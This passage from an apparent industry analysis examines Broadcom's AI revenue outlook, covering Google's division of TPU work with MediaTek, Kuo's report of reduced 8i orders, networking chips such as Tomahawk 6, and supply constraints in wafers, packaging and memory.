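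MediaTek is best known for smartphone chips. In the 8t, Google designs the compute die and MediaTek provides the I/O die, which handles connections to other chips, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). That paper argues that Google's main motive was the cost of memory. Broadcom buys the high-bandwidth memory for the TPUs it supplies and adds 15% to 20% to the price, whereas Google buys the memory for the 8t itself.

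The markup becomes expensive at Google's volumes. If each chip contained $5,000 of memory (an invented price), Google would pay Broadcom an extra $750 to $1,000 per chip, or $3 billion to $4 billion a year on four million chips.

The 8t is therefore halfway between the two alternatives. Google has taken over some of Broadcom's work and given another supplier the rest, including the fast links that Tan considers one of Broadcom's greatest strengths.

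| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training | Inference | Inference for larger models and very long inputs |
| Outside design partner | MediaTek | Broadcom | Broadcom |
| Peak low-precision operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion | About 20 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 576 GB |
| Progress | Production due to start in late 2026 | Production shipments began by early August 2026 | Announced November 9, 2026 |

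The figures for the 8i Max are based on *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026), which reported that it has twice the computing power and memory of the 8i.

On the same day, Google announced the 8tx, an inference chip for confidential data, but based it on the 8t. If MediaTek is also involved in the 8tx, as seems likely, the division between Broadcom's inference chips and MediaTek's training chips is already starting to become less clear.

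MediaTek's chip may cost 20% to 30% less than Broadcom's, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*. But the article reverses the two companies' roles, saying that MediaTek makes the inference chip and Broadcom the training chip, so the figure may not be a fair comparison of the 8t and 8i.

### How much business could MediaTek take?

In April, Counterpoint Research forecast that MediaTek's TPU shipments would grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly five million in 2028. That would be 26% of all custom AI server chips and would make MediaTek the second-largest supplier, behind Broadcom. The forecast doesn't include any work MediaTek might win on Meta's MTIA.

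Much of this growth depends on the 8t's successor, code-named Humufish, which isn't in production yet. It may use an Intel packaging method called EMIB-T, which connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. In April, MediaTek and Intel were still qualifying the method and didn't plan mass production until late 2027. Poor yields at Intel or problems at the substrate makers could delay Humufish, and MediaTek also needs enough of TSMC's packaging capacity for its other chips. Tan warns about these manufacturing problems, but they affect 2028 much more than 2027.

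Investors have argued about MediaTek since June, when the investment bank Macquarie downgraded Broadcom's shares. Macquarie said Tan had admitted on the June call that Broadcom was gradually losing some of its share of the TPU business, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). That goes somewhat further than Tan's words, since he had said only that he expected Google to use other suppliers as well.

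Macquarie's forecast is less alarming than the downgrade. It expects Broadcom's share of revenue from the TPU program to fall from 95% in 2026 to 80% later in the decade, according to TMGM's *A Critical Turning Point for the AI Chip Supply Chain*. If the program's total revenue doubled in that time, Broadcom's revenue from it would still grow by 68%.

By mid-July Broadcom's shares had fallen about a fifth from their record high, partly because investors feared that MediaTek would take some of its TPU business. Morgan Stanley thought these fears were overdone and that Broadcom remained one of the main beneficiaries of the AI boom, according to TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026).

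### Is Broadcom faster and better?

In September, Tan responded to the concerns about MediaTek by telling analysts that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i, ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had begun earlier. He also said Broadcom's advantages in SerDes, connections between chips, memory integration and packaging were "very deep moats for any competitor to cross".

The timing fits Counterpoint Research's April prediction that the 8t would enter production in late 2026, several months after Broadcom's first production shipments of the 8i. If the 8t really did start first, Broadcom was much quicker.

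One pair of chips isn't a very fair comparison, however. The 8t was MediaTek's first TPU, and Google had taken on the compute die and the memory purchasing at the same time. Both companies should be faster on the next one. The delay doesn't seem to have deterred Google, since it has already chosen MediaTek for later chips.

Tan also claimed that the 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin. This can't be true when comparing single chips. A Rubin GPU has two compute dies and can perform about 35 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, roughly three and a half times as many as the 8i. It also reads its memory at about 22 terabytes a second, compared with 8.6 for the 8i. Even the 8i Max has well under two-thirds of Rubin's peak arithmetic speed.

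Tan may have meant performance per watt or per dollar, or performance on Google's own models. Rubin's two compute dies are together rated at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so an 8i that drew less than about 700 watts would read more data per watt than Rubin. The 8i could also be much cheaper. But Tan gave no test results and didn't name a workload, so his claim is weak evidence that Google couldn't get an equally good chip elsewhere.

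### Marvell and the next TPUs

In August, Google announced an agreement with another supplier, Marvell, to develop custom AI chips, and Broadcom's shares fell 3.9% that afternoon, according to StockStory's *Why Broadcom (AVGO) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). The Next Web had earlier reported that Google and Marvell were discussing a chip for processing data in memory and an additional TPU for inference. An inference TPU from Marvell would threaten Broadcom more directly than the 8t does, because inference is the part of Google's business that Broadcom has kept.

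MediaTek has also won more work. In June, Kuo reported that it would be Google's only development partner for a later TPU, code-named Triggerfish, which will use a newer type of high-bandwidth memory (via Asianet Newsable).

None of this should greatly affect Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027. An accelerator takes years to develop, so a chip that Marvell began in August 2026 is unlikely to ship in volume before fiscal 2028. Tan also said in September that Broadcom was already developing the TPUs that Google would need in 2028 and 2029. Whether Broadcom meets its 2027 forecast depends more on how Google divides its orders between existing chips.

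### Ming-Chi Kuo's report of November 20

Kuo works for TF International Securities and is best known for reports on Apple's plans, which he pieces together by surveying companies in the supply chain. On the evening of November 20, 2026, in China, he published a survey of Google's TPU plans. 界面新闻's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) summarized the findings:

- Google had reduced 2027 shipments of the Broadcom-designed 8i series by about one million units, or about 20%.
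- Most of the reduction was in the 8i Max, which costs more than the ordinary 8i.
- Google expected to increase 2027 shipments of the MediaTek-designed 8t series but had not settled the details.

According to Kuo, Google moved some of its plans from inference to training because short supplies of parts and limited electricity at its data centers kept it from having all the chips it wanted. Google had stressed for months that research on its most advanced models would get computing power first. Kuo's explanation had little to do with the quality of Broadcom's chips.

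If Kuo is right, this is a disadvantage of Google's decision to split the generation between two suppliers. When Broadcom supplied both kinds of chip, it had little reason to care whether Google used them for training or inference. Now it loses revenue when Google shifts its priorities toward training, even if the 8i is excellent.

A survey of suppliers can reveal a change in plans before the companies announce it. But suppliers usually see only their own part of an order and may not know whether a customer has canceled or postponed it. Google has promised to spend a large sum with Broadcom over several years, so it might make up for a smaller order in 2027 with a larger one later. Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the report. Analysts will presumably ask about it on December 9.

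### Are Anthropic's chips part of the cut?

The published summary doesn't make clear whether Kuo's total covers only the TPUs that Google buys or also those that Broadcom supplies for Anthropic. The difference matters because Tan expects Anthropic to deploy five gigawatts of the 8i in 2027.

A cut of one million units, or 20%, implies that Google reduced its plan from about five million chips to four million. If each 8i needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, as each accelerator in OpenAI's Jalapeño racks does, Anthropic's five gigawatts would power four million chips. That is the entire reduced total, so none would be left for Google.

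So if Anthropic's chips are in the total, either the average chip draws a lot more power than that or Anthropic won't get its five gigawatts in 2027. The first is quite possible, because an 8i Max contains twice as much silicon. If it also draws twice as much power, two million would use five gigawatts. If Kuo counted only Google's own purchases, the report is not evidence against Tan's plans for Anthropic.

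### What the cut could cost Broadcom

Under the same power assumption, a million ordinary 8i chips would need 1.25 gigawatts. At $11.5 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, they would bring Broadcom $14 billion to $25 billion, or 13% to 22% of its $115 billion forecast. The loss could be larger because most of the chips were the more expensive kind.

Broadcom may be able to sell some of that capacity to another customer. Tan said in September that demand exceeded the forecast, and Anthropic can use the same chips. This would work if Google lacks electricity and Anthropic has data centers with power to spare, but not if parts are short, because then Broadcom couldn't make the extra chips for anyone. Kuo gave both reasons without saying how much each contributed. Broadcom may also have left some of Google's plans out of the forecast, since it doesn't count everything its customers ask for.

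Broadcom's shares fell more than 12% after the report, according to *【美股盤前】郭明錤爆Google大砍TPU訂單！博通股價崩12%* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Broadcom has about 4.9 billion shares, so a fall of that size is worth around $200 billion at late-November prices. That is many times the revenue Broadcom would lose in 2027, and only part of that revenue would have been profit. Investors must have been worried about more than one year's orders, perhaps because Google is Broadcom's longest-standing customer and the one best able to pay.

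## How much of the forecast comes from networking chips?

Networking chips will probably bring in about 30% of Broadcom's AI revenue in fiscal 2027, or roughly $35 billion of the $115 billion forecast. Broadcom hasn't said how much of the forecast comes from networking. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, networking's share of AI revenue was 33%, almost 40% and 27%.

Broadcom's networking business depends less on who designs the accelerators. If Google buys more TPUs from MediaTek and fewer from Broadcom, it still has to connect the chips, and its April agreement with Broadcom covers networking parts for its AI racks.

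### Why accelerators need a network

A leading model is too large for one chip. If it has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the weights alone fill 1,000 gigabytes. A TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of memory, so at least four chips have to share the model and exchange intermediate results for every token. In training, thousands of chips process different examples and then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step.

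Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, matters most in training. If each accelerator has to send 100 gigabytes before the next step can begin, a link that carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second takes four seconds. A link eight times as fast takes half a second. Engineers can overlap some of the sending with calculation, but the accelerators sit idle while the rest is sent.

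Delay can matter more in inference. A system that gives one user 1,000 tokens a second has a millisecond for each token. If the model has 60 layers and each requires two exchanges between chips, one microsecond of delay per exchange adds up to 120 microseconds, or 12% of the available time. Extra bandwidth helps little when the messages are small.

Networks also lose data. Ordinary Ethernet, the standard that connects computers in most offices and data centers, allows a switch to discard packets when too many arrive at once, and the sender then has to resend them. Someone loading a web page barely notices the delay, but in a training cluster thousands of accelerators may have to wait for one missing packet.

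The network uses electricity that could otherwise power accelerators. About 70% of the power in a large network goes to optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, according to Broadcom product manager Peter Del Vecchio in The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*.

### How a faster switch saves a layer

Scale-up networks link the accelerators in a rack or tightly connected cluster so that they can work almost as one processor. Scale-out networks connect the racks to one another, usually at lower speed.

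The rack for OpenAI's Jalapeño is a good example of scale-up. Each of its 128 accelerators can send 600 gigabytes a second, for a total of 614.4 terabits a second, which is exactly the capacity of the rack's six Tomahawk 6 switch chips. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, each accelerator has 24 lanes, enough for four to every switch chip. Any accelerator can then reach any other through a single switch. Del Vecchio told All About Circuits that scale-up designers want this single hop because it reduces delay and makes congestion easier to manage.

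Larger networks need several layers of switches, and a faster chip can remove a layer. Suppose an operator needs 128 ports of 800 gigabits a second. One Tomahawk 6 provides them all. Its predecessor, Tomahawk 5, has only 64 such ports, so the operator would need six of the older chips, four with 32 ports facing outward and 32 inward, and two to connect those four.

The number of ports on each switch limits the size of a two-layer cluster. Each lower switch uses half its ports for accelerators and half for links to the upper layer. Tomahawk 6 has 512 ports at 200 gigabits a second, so each lower switch serves 256 accelerators, and each upper switch can connect 512 lower switches. The largest possible cluster has 512 × 256, or 131,072, accelerators. Tomahawk 5 has half as many ports, so its limit is 256 × 128, or 32,768, and anything larger needs a third layer.

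| Network for 131,072 accelerators | Tomahawk 6 | Tomahawk 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per chip, in terabits per second | 102.4 | 51.2 |
| Ports at 200 gigabits per second | 512 | 256 |
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Switch chips in each layer | 512 + 256 | 1,024 + 1,024 + 512 |
| Total switch chips | 768 | 2,560 |
| Total switch ports | 393,216 | 655,360 |

A network built with the older chips needs 3.3 times as many switches and 67% more ports, most of which need an optical transceiver. It also uses about twice as much power.

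This example gives each accelerator only one 200-gigabit link. An operator would need eight such networks side by side to match the 200 gigabytes a second that each Jalapeño can send outside its rack. That would take 6,144 Tomahawk 6 chips, or one for every 21 accelerators.

Customers save money with faster switches partly because they buy fewer of them, which isn't obviously good for Broadcom. To compensate, Broadcom has to charge more for each chip or sell into larger clusters. The Next Platform points out that networks have so far grown fast enough to make up the difference.

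### Tomahawk 6 and its successors

Broadcom launched Tomahawk 6 in June 2025. Broadcom (2026) announced on March 12 that the chip was shipping in production volume, less than three quarters after the first samples. One version has 512 SerDes lanes at 200 gigabits a second, and the other has 1,024 at 100 gigabits. Both versions have the same total capacity, but the second suits customers whose equipment still uses the slower lanes.

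In June 2026, Tan called Tomahawk 6 the industry's only 100-terabit Ethernet switch and said Broadcom had been shipping it for over a year. Both claims were slightly overstated. Cisco had announced a chip with the same capacity in February, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026), though customers may not have had it yet. Broadcom's earliest shipments must have been samples. In September, Tan claimed only that Broadcom had been first to market.

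Marvell is also working on a 100-terabit chip. Liu (2026) reported in *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development* that the company expects further gains in switch performance to depend on faster SerDes and better packaging. Tan lists the same two technologies among Broadcom's main advantages.

Broadcom's next chip, Tomahawk 7, doubles the capacity again to about 200 terabits a second and uses SerDes at 400 gigabits per lane. Broadcom had sent the design for fabrication by September. If samples arrive in early 2027 and the chip then takes as long to reach volume production as Tomahawk 6 did, it will contribute little to fiscal 2027 revenue.

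Tomahawk Ultra is a separate design for scale-up networks. It handles 51.2 terabits a second, half as much as Tomahawk 6, but passes data through in 250 nanoseconds, according to The Component Club's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk Ultra* (2025). A conference talk by Broadcom (2026) lists two ways to prevent data loss in these networks. With link-level retry, neighboring devices resend a damaged packet immediately, without waiting for the original sender to detect the error. With credit-based flow control, a device transmits only when the next one has room.

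Broadcom began shipping Tomahawk Ultra in July 2025, but Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, said in September 2026 that deployment in scale-up networks was just starting. Some customers, including OpenAI, use Tomahawk 6 for scale-up instead.

Broadcom's other networking chips cover shorter and longer distances. PCI Express switches connect chips inside a server, and network interface cards connect the server to the network. Jericho 4 links data centers up to 100 kilometers apart, so a customer that can't get enough electricity at one site can use several sites as a single cluster.

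Broadcom also supplies parts for the optical links. Its digital signal processors (DSPs) sit in the transceivers and correct signals that were distorted on the way. It also makes three kinds of laser: one with a built-in modulator that writes data onto the light, one that produces a steady beam for a separate modulator, and a cheaper kind for short links. Tan says demand for lasers far exceeds supply, and Broadcom is expanding its factories.

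### Copper or optics?

Tan wants customers to stay on copper for as long as they can. A passive copper cable contains no electronics, so it uses no power of its own, adds very little delay and rarely fails. An optical link needs a light source, a modulator and a detector, and usually a digital signal processor at each end. In a cluster with hundreds of thousands of these links, one is nearly always about to fail.

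Copper links have to be short because fast signals fade quickly in a wire. Doubling the speed shortens the usable length unless the SerDes gets better at recovering a faint signal. Tomahawk 5, with lanes at 100 gigabits a second, could drive copper links up to four meters long. Operators therefore have to place copper-connected servers close together, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted, and use optics for longer links. This is why copper remains common in scale-up networks but not between distant racks.

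Broadcom also has a commercial reason to favor copper, since customers are more likely to buy its switches if its SerDes can drive long cables well. Tan told analysts in June that Broadcom's 200- and 400-gigabit SerDes would support copper within racks, including cables that attach directly to the chip package so that the signal doesn't cross the circuit board.

The main alternative is co-packaged optics. In an ordinary optical switch, electrical signals travel across the board to transceivers plugged into the front of the box. Co-packaged optics puts the parts that convert electricity to light inside the switch chip's package, so the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance and need less power.

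Broadcom's co-packaged switch, Bailly, can reduce power use by up to 70% compared with pluggable transceivers, and Meta has tested it in its data centers, according to *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货*, 许's account of research by the market analysts TrendForce. If optics use 70% of a network's power and co-packaging saves 70% of that, it would cut the network's total power use by almost half. That is the best case, but customers short of electricity have good reason to want the switch.

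Customers can't yet get much co-packaged optics. TrendForce found that Broadcom was still shipping Bailly, its co-packaged optics switch, in small quantities and that Nvidia had only begun to ship its own version to selected partners. Few suppliers can make the optical parts with good yields, and new factories for them take a long time to build. Co-packaged optics also needs the same advanced packaging capacity as AI accelerators. Customers that stay on copper avoid these shortages and a repair problem, since a technician can swap a pluggable transceiver in minutes, while a fault inside the package may require replacing the whole switch.

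DIGITIMES's *What Nvidia and Broadcom's CPO bets reveal about the future of AI* (2026) argues that 3.2-terabit connections will push copper to its limits. It projects that the co-packaged optics market will grow by 142% a year from 2026 to 2030, which would make it about 34 times as large. A 3.2-terabit port typically combines eight lanes of 400 gigabits, the speed of the SerDes in Tomahawk 7, Broadcom's next switch, so that switch will be the hardest test of Tan's preference for copper. But Broadcom sells parts for both copper and optical links, so it shouldn't lose much if customers move to optics sooner than he expects.

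### Ethernet against Nvidia's networks

Nvidia sells three competing networks. NVLink is for scale-up, InfiniBand is for scale-out, and Spectrum-X is Nvidia's own version of Ethernet.

NVLink lets GPUs read one another's memory directly. Nvidia designs the GPUs, links, switches and software together, so a customer can buy a complete rack that works without much further engineering. The drawback is that the customer depends on Nvidia. Ethernet lets a customer connect different companies' accelerators and choose among several switch suppliers.

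Tan says Tomahawk Ultra performs as well as any earlier scale-up network on delay and lost data, but he gave no test results. Its 250-nanosecond delay covers only the switch, while an accelerator has to wait for the whole exchange, including preparing and receiving the message.

A large group of companies wants an alternative to NVLink. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) describes designs that the switch maker Arista released in October with partners including AMD, Meta, Microsoft and Broadcom. The designs use ESUN, a form of Ethernet adapted for scale-up. Adoption is still early. A report by the market research firm Dell’Oro Group on the second quarter of 2026 found that Ethernet sales for AI clusters were mainly for scale-out and for links between data centers.

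Ethernet has done much better in scale-out. InfiniBand was the obvious early choice because it came from supercomputing, which had long needed low delay and reliable delivery. ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025) put InfiniBand's market share at over 80% in late 2023. By 2025, Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Ethernet had gained many of InfiniBand's features by then, and large buyers didn't want to depend on Nvidia for the network as well as the GPUs.

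InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 as Nvidia shipped more Blackwell Ultra systems, according to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*. Ethernet sales more than doubled, leaving Ethernet with about two-thirds of the market. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reported that Ethernet extended its lead again in the second quarter.

Broadcom doesn't get all the benefit when customers choose Ethernet, because they may buy Nvidia's Spectrum-X switches. Nvidia tunes those switches to work with its own network cards and GPUs, so buyers get a common standard and can still go to one supplier when something goes wrong. Nvidia and Celestica together had nearly half of Ethernet switch sales in AI clusters, according to Dell'Oro's March report. Of the two, only Celestica's sales help Broadcom, because Celestica builds many of its switches around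 Broadcom's chips.

Broadcom's position is strongest with its own accelerator customers, who have little reason to connect non-Nvidia chips with an Nvidia network. Kawwas said in September that nearly all the large companies building XPUs with Broadcom had deployed Tomahawk 6. Companies that don't use its XPUs were also buying the switch, and some were using Broadcom's chips for scale-up in GPU clusters.

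### Networking's share of AI revenue

In March, Tan expected networking to stay between 33% and 40% of AI revenue. In June, when the share had reached almost 40%, he told analysts that this was probably as high as it would go and that around 30% was more likely, according to MarketBeat's transcript. He attributed the high share to an unusual coincidence of large networking sales to both XPU customers and companies that used other accelerators.

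Networking's share then fell to 27% in the third quarter, below both of his estimates, because accelerator sales grew much faster. Accelerator sales nearly doubled, from about $6.5 billion to $12.2 billion, while networking sales rose from about $4.3 billion to $4.5 billion.

Much of the accelerator growth came from Ironwood, a Google TPU. TPUs within a cluster connect directly to each other through links that Google designed, so they probably need fewer of Broadcom's switches than a chip like Jalapeño. Networking's share also falls when the memory inside each accelerator becomes more expensive, even if customers buy the same number of switches.

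Supply may have held networking back as well. JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur had heard that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for 2027. Kawwas called the chip a phenomenal success but didn't say whether Sur was right. Dell'Oro expects supply, rather than demand, to limit the market for at least another year or two.

Broadcom's 2027 revenue could divide in several ways:

| Networking's share | Networking in a $100 billion year | Networking in a $115 billion year | Accelerators in a $115 billion year |
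|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as in the third quarter | $27 billion | $31 billion | $84 billion |
| 30%, Tan's June estimate | $30 billion | $35 billion | $81 billion |
| 33%, as in the first quarter | $33 billion | $38 billion | $77 billion |
| 40%, the second-quarter peak | $40 billion | $46 billion | $69 billion |

The best guess seems to be that networking chips make up about 30% of the forecast. Their share was 32% over the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 combined, and Tan said in September that he expected networking to grow as fast as accelerators over the next few years. But the planned TPU deliveries to Anthropic could easily keep the share closer to 27%.

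Networking's share of AI revenue affects Broadcom's profit. Kirsten Spears, then the company's chief financial officer, said in June that AI networking had "very rich margins", while accelerators had lower ones. If gross margins were a hypothetical 75% on networking and 50% on accelerators, raising networking's share of $115 billion in AI revenue from 27% to 40% would add $3.7 billion of gross profit.

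Sales of networking chips to GPU users also make Broadcom slightly less dependent on its six accelerator customers. Tan spoke in September as if the whole forecast came from those six, but AI semiconductor revenue includes switches for other companies' clusters. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) names Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI among the large buyers of Ethernet equipment, along with Google and Meta. Not all of that equipment contains Broadcom's chips, and a general fall in AI spending would reduce these sales too. These sales would help Broadcom most if one of its accelerator customers lost business to a competitor that used GPUs.

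The estimate of $11.5 billion per gigawatt counts these sales as if they came from the six customers. If networking makes up 30% of the $115 billion and a third of that goes to GPU clusters (Broadcom hasn't disclosed the real proportion), the estimate falls to $10.4 billion.

Networking revenue would have to grow extremely fast to keep a 30% share in fiscal 2028, reaching $69 billion of the forecast $230 billion. In February, Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030* (2026) predicted that spending on switches for AI clusters would reach $100 billion around the end of the decade. That total covers complete switches from every supplier, including Nvidia, and chips make up only part of a switch's price. Broadcom's figure includes lasers, network cards and other parts that Dell'Oro leaves out, but these seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.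 Unless the market is growing much faster than Dell'Oro expected, accelerators will have to supply well over 70% of the revenue forecast for fiscal 2028.

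## Has Broadcom secured enough supply?

Broadcom has probably secured enough parts to reach its forecast of about $115 billion for fiscal 2027, but not enough to sell customers everything they want. By May 2026 it had promised to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Its customers also need server memory, electricity and finished buildings, which Broadcom can't secure for them.

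### How the claim changed from March to September

In March, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had secured the supply chain needed for more than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027, and capacity for key components from 2026 through 2028.

Tan was more cautious about the later years in June. According to a summary of that call by VectorShift (2026), Broadcom had secured its supply for 2026 and 2027 but was still working on 2028 and 2029. This could be consistent with the March claim, since a company can have its wafers for 2028 and still be short of substrates, but the March claim didn't establish that 2028 was settled. Tan also said that money alone wasn't enough to get more supply, though Broadcom could largely meet customers' requests for extra chips.

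On Broadcom's September call, Tan said the company had secured the supply for its forecasts of $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. He said demand for 2027 was higher than the forecast and that Broadcom would "work to improve supply". Apparently, Broadcom had secured the 2028 supply over the summer, while supply for 2027 had become tighter. Tan didn't say whether this was because customers had raised their orders or because parts had become harder to get.

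### What can "secured" mean?

A chip company can secure supply in several ways, and some are much firmer than others:

| Arrangement | What the buyer gives | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | A forecast of its needs, sometimes with a deposit | The supplier may favor another customer |
| Purchase commitment | A promise to buy a minimum quantity | The supplier may produce less than it planned |
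| Prepayment | Cash in advance, often for new equipment | The new equipment may start late |
| Joint investment | Part of the cost of a factory, in return for output | The new factory may have poor yields |

Nvidia has gone well beyond reserving supply. In October it committed billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). The suppliers include the substrate makers Ibiden and Unimicron and the packaging company Amkor. The extra supply should arrive from 2027 through 2028.

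Nvidia is paying for new capacity, so these deals don't necessarily reduce Broadcom's supply. But the suppliers have only so many engineers and can buy only so many machines, and they will presumably serve Nvidia first because it paid for the expansion. Broadcom may find it harder to get extra parts in 2027 than in 2026.

### The commitments in Broadcom's filings

Broadcom publishes its purchase commitments every quarter. The figure covers only binding agreements that specify quantities, prices and approximate timing. It leaves out agreements that Broadcom can cancel without penalty and those with a year or less remaining.

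| Date | Rest of fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2025 | $106 million | $12 million | $10 million | $132 million |
| February 1, 2026 | $28 million | $12 million | $10 million | $54 million |
| May 3, 2026 | $22 million | $55.2 billion | $72.9 billion | $128.1 billion |

The November figures come from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Broadcom's accounts. The November figure for fiscal 2026 covers the whole year, and each total includes $4 million for fiscal 2029.

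Broadcom therefore had almost no long-term purchase commitments a month before Tan made his claim in March. Short-term orders can't account for much of the supply he called secured, because an order with less than a year to run on February 1, 2026, would end by February 1, 2027, only three months into fiscal 2027. Unless Broadcom signed big contracts in February, most of that supply must have depended on agreements it could still cancel or on less formal promises from suppliers.

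By May the claim had much better support. Broadcom (2026) does not name the suppliers or break down its $55.2 billion of commitments for fiscal 2027, but the total can be compared with what the chips should cost to make. Broadcom doesn't publish its gross margin on AI revenue. At a 50% margin, $115 billion of sales would require $57.5 billion of parts and manufacturing, and at 60% it would require $46 billion. The commitments would cover almost all of the first amount and exceed the second.

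At the same margins, costs in fiscal 2028 would be $92 billion to $115 billion. The $72.9 billion of commitments would cover 63% to 79% of that, a large share for a year that was still 18 months away.

The comparison is rough, because Broadcom will turn some of the parts it buys late in fiscal 2027 into sales in fiscal 2028, and some of the money may be for complete racks. In June an investment partner took over certain Broadcom agreements to buy AI racks, so Broadcom had evidently been buying more than chip parts. The more of the $128.1 billion that was for racks, the less it shows about chip supply.

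The commitments also create a risk if customers change their plans. At a 50% margin, $128.1 billion of parts would be enough for chips that sell for about $256 billion. At the same date, customers had firmly committed to buy $164.6 billion from Broadcom, including software. So Broadcom seems to have committed to parts for considerably more chips than its customers had firmly promised to buy. It could use spare memory in another customer's accelerator, but it couldn't do much with wafers already printed with OpenAI's or Meta's design.

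Oddly, Broadcom warns in the same filing that it generally has no long-term capacity commitments from its contract manufacturers, and that it places nearly all of this work through purchase orders with no minimum quantities. It gives a similar warning about its materials suppliers. Companies often carry such warnings over from one report to the next, so these may be out of date. Or they may be true of most suppliers, with the $128.1 billion concentrated in a few exceptional contracts.

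### Leading-edge wafers

A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across, on which a factory prints many copies of a chip. "Leading-edge" wafers are made with the newest processes, which fit the most transistors into a given area and use the least power per calculation. TSMC makes nearly all of Broadcom's wafers.

A factory takes three or four months to finish a leading-edge wafer, and packaging and testing add more weeks. For Broadcom to ship a chip by the end of October 2027, TSMC has to start the wafer by about that spring. A new factory takes years to build, so most of the capacity for fiscal 2027 must already exist or be close to completion. Broadcom could get extra wafers if TSMC increased output at its existing factories or gave Broadcom another customer's share.

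Broadcom believes it uses a "meaningful portion" of TSMC's total capacity. But it warns that TSMC could give priority to other customers, including Broadcom's competitors, and reduce or end deliveries at short notice. An abrupt cut seems very unlikely, because TSMC has a strong incentive to keep one of its largest customers. The more likely problem is that Broadcom can't get more capacity than TSMC has already allotted to it. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), published on December 4, describes wafers as still in short supply.

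Samsung could eventually provide an alternative. In July, Samsung and Broadcom agreed on a deal worth more than $200 billion through 2030, according to TechSpot's *Samsung lands Broadcom AI chip deal worth more than $200 billion* (2026). Samsung will make Broadcom's next-generation communications chips, and *Samsung Wins $200 Billion Broadcom Contract For 2nm AI Chips* (Leong, 2026) describes the deal as covering AI chips made with Samsung's 2-nanometer process. That averages about $45 billion a year, far more than Samsung's contract chipmaking business earned in 2025, so the deal probably includes a lot of memory.

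The deal will do little for wafer supply in fiscal 2027. Engineers design a chip for one factory's process, so to move it elsewhere they have to redo much of the physical design, test the new version and improve its yield. Broadcom calls such moves lengthy and often expensive. Its current TPUs will stay at TSMC, and Samsung is more likely to help from fiscal 2028 onward.

### Advanced packaging

Advanced packaging joins the separate pieces of an accelerator. In its main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC mounts the compute dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and then attaches the assembly to a substrate. The interposer's short, dense wires let the processor read its memory quickly.

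TSMC does most of the packaging, for Nvidia as well as Broadcom, and EconoTimes lists packaging among Broadcom's constraints in December. ASE and Amkor can do some of the steps.

Larger accelerators use up packaging capacity faster. TSMC makes many interposers on one round wafer, and doubling their area more than halves the number that fit, because larger rectangles leave more unused space around the edge. A wafer that holds 20 interposers of one size might hold only eight or nine of twice that size. The TPU 8i Max has twice as much silicon as the ordinary 8i. If Google has cut its order for the Max, as Kuo reported, Broadcom might be able to package two ordinary chips, or slightly more, in place of each Max, which could partly offset the loss.

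### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory comes in stacks of about a dozen thin chips, with thousands of vertical wires running through them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it.

If each 8i accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, as before, the five gigawatts planned for Anthropic would contain four million of them. A common memory stack holds 36 gigabytes in 12 chips, so an 8i with 288 gigabytes would need eight stacks. Anthropic's order alone would then take 32 million stacks, or 384 million memory chips.

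Broadcom can't sell an accelerator that has only seven of its eight memory stacks. The scarcest input limits how many accelerators it can make. If Broadcom had enough wafers for five million accelerators but enough memory for only four million, it could make four million, and buying more wafers wouldn't help. This is why securing supply takes more than money, and why a bottleneck can move from one supplier to another within months.

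Broadcom warns that suppliers may ration memory chips, raise prices or put other buyers first. More than three-quarters of its manufacturing materials come from five suppliers, some of which are the only source of what they make. By early September, the computer maker HP expected memory costs to keep rising, although more slowly than before, according to CRN.

Higher memory prices would actually help Broadcom reach $115 billion without shipping any more chips, because it resells the memory inside each accelerator.

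### Substrates and T-glass

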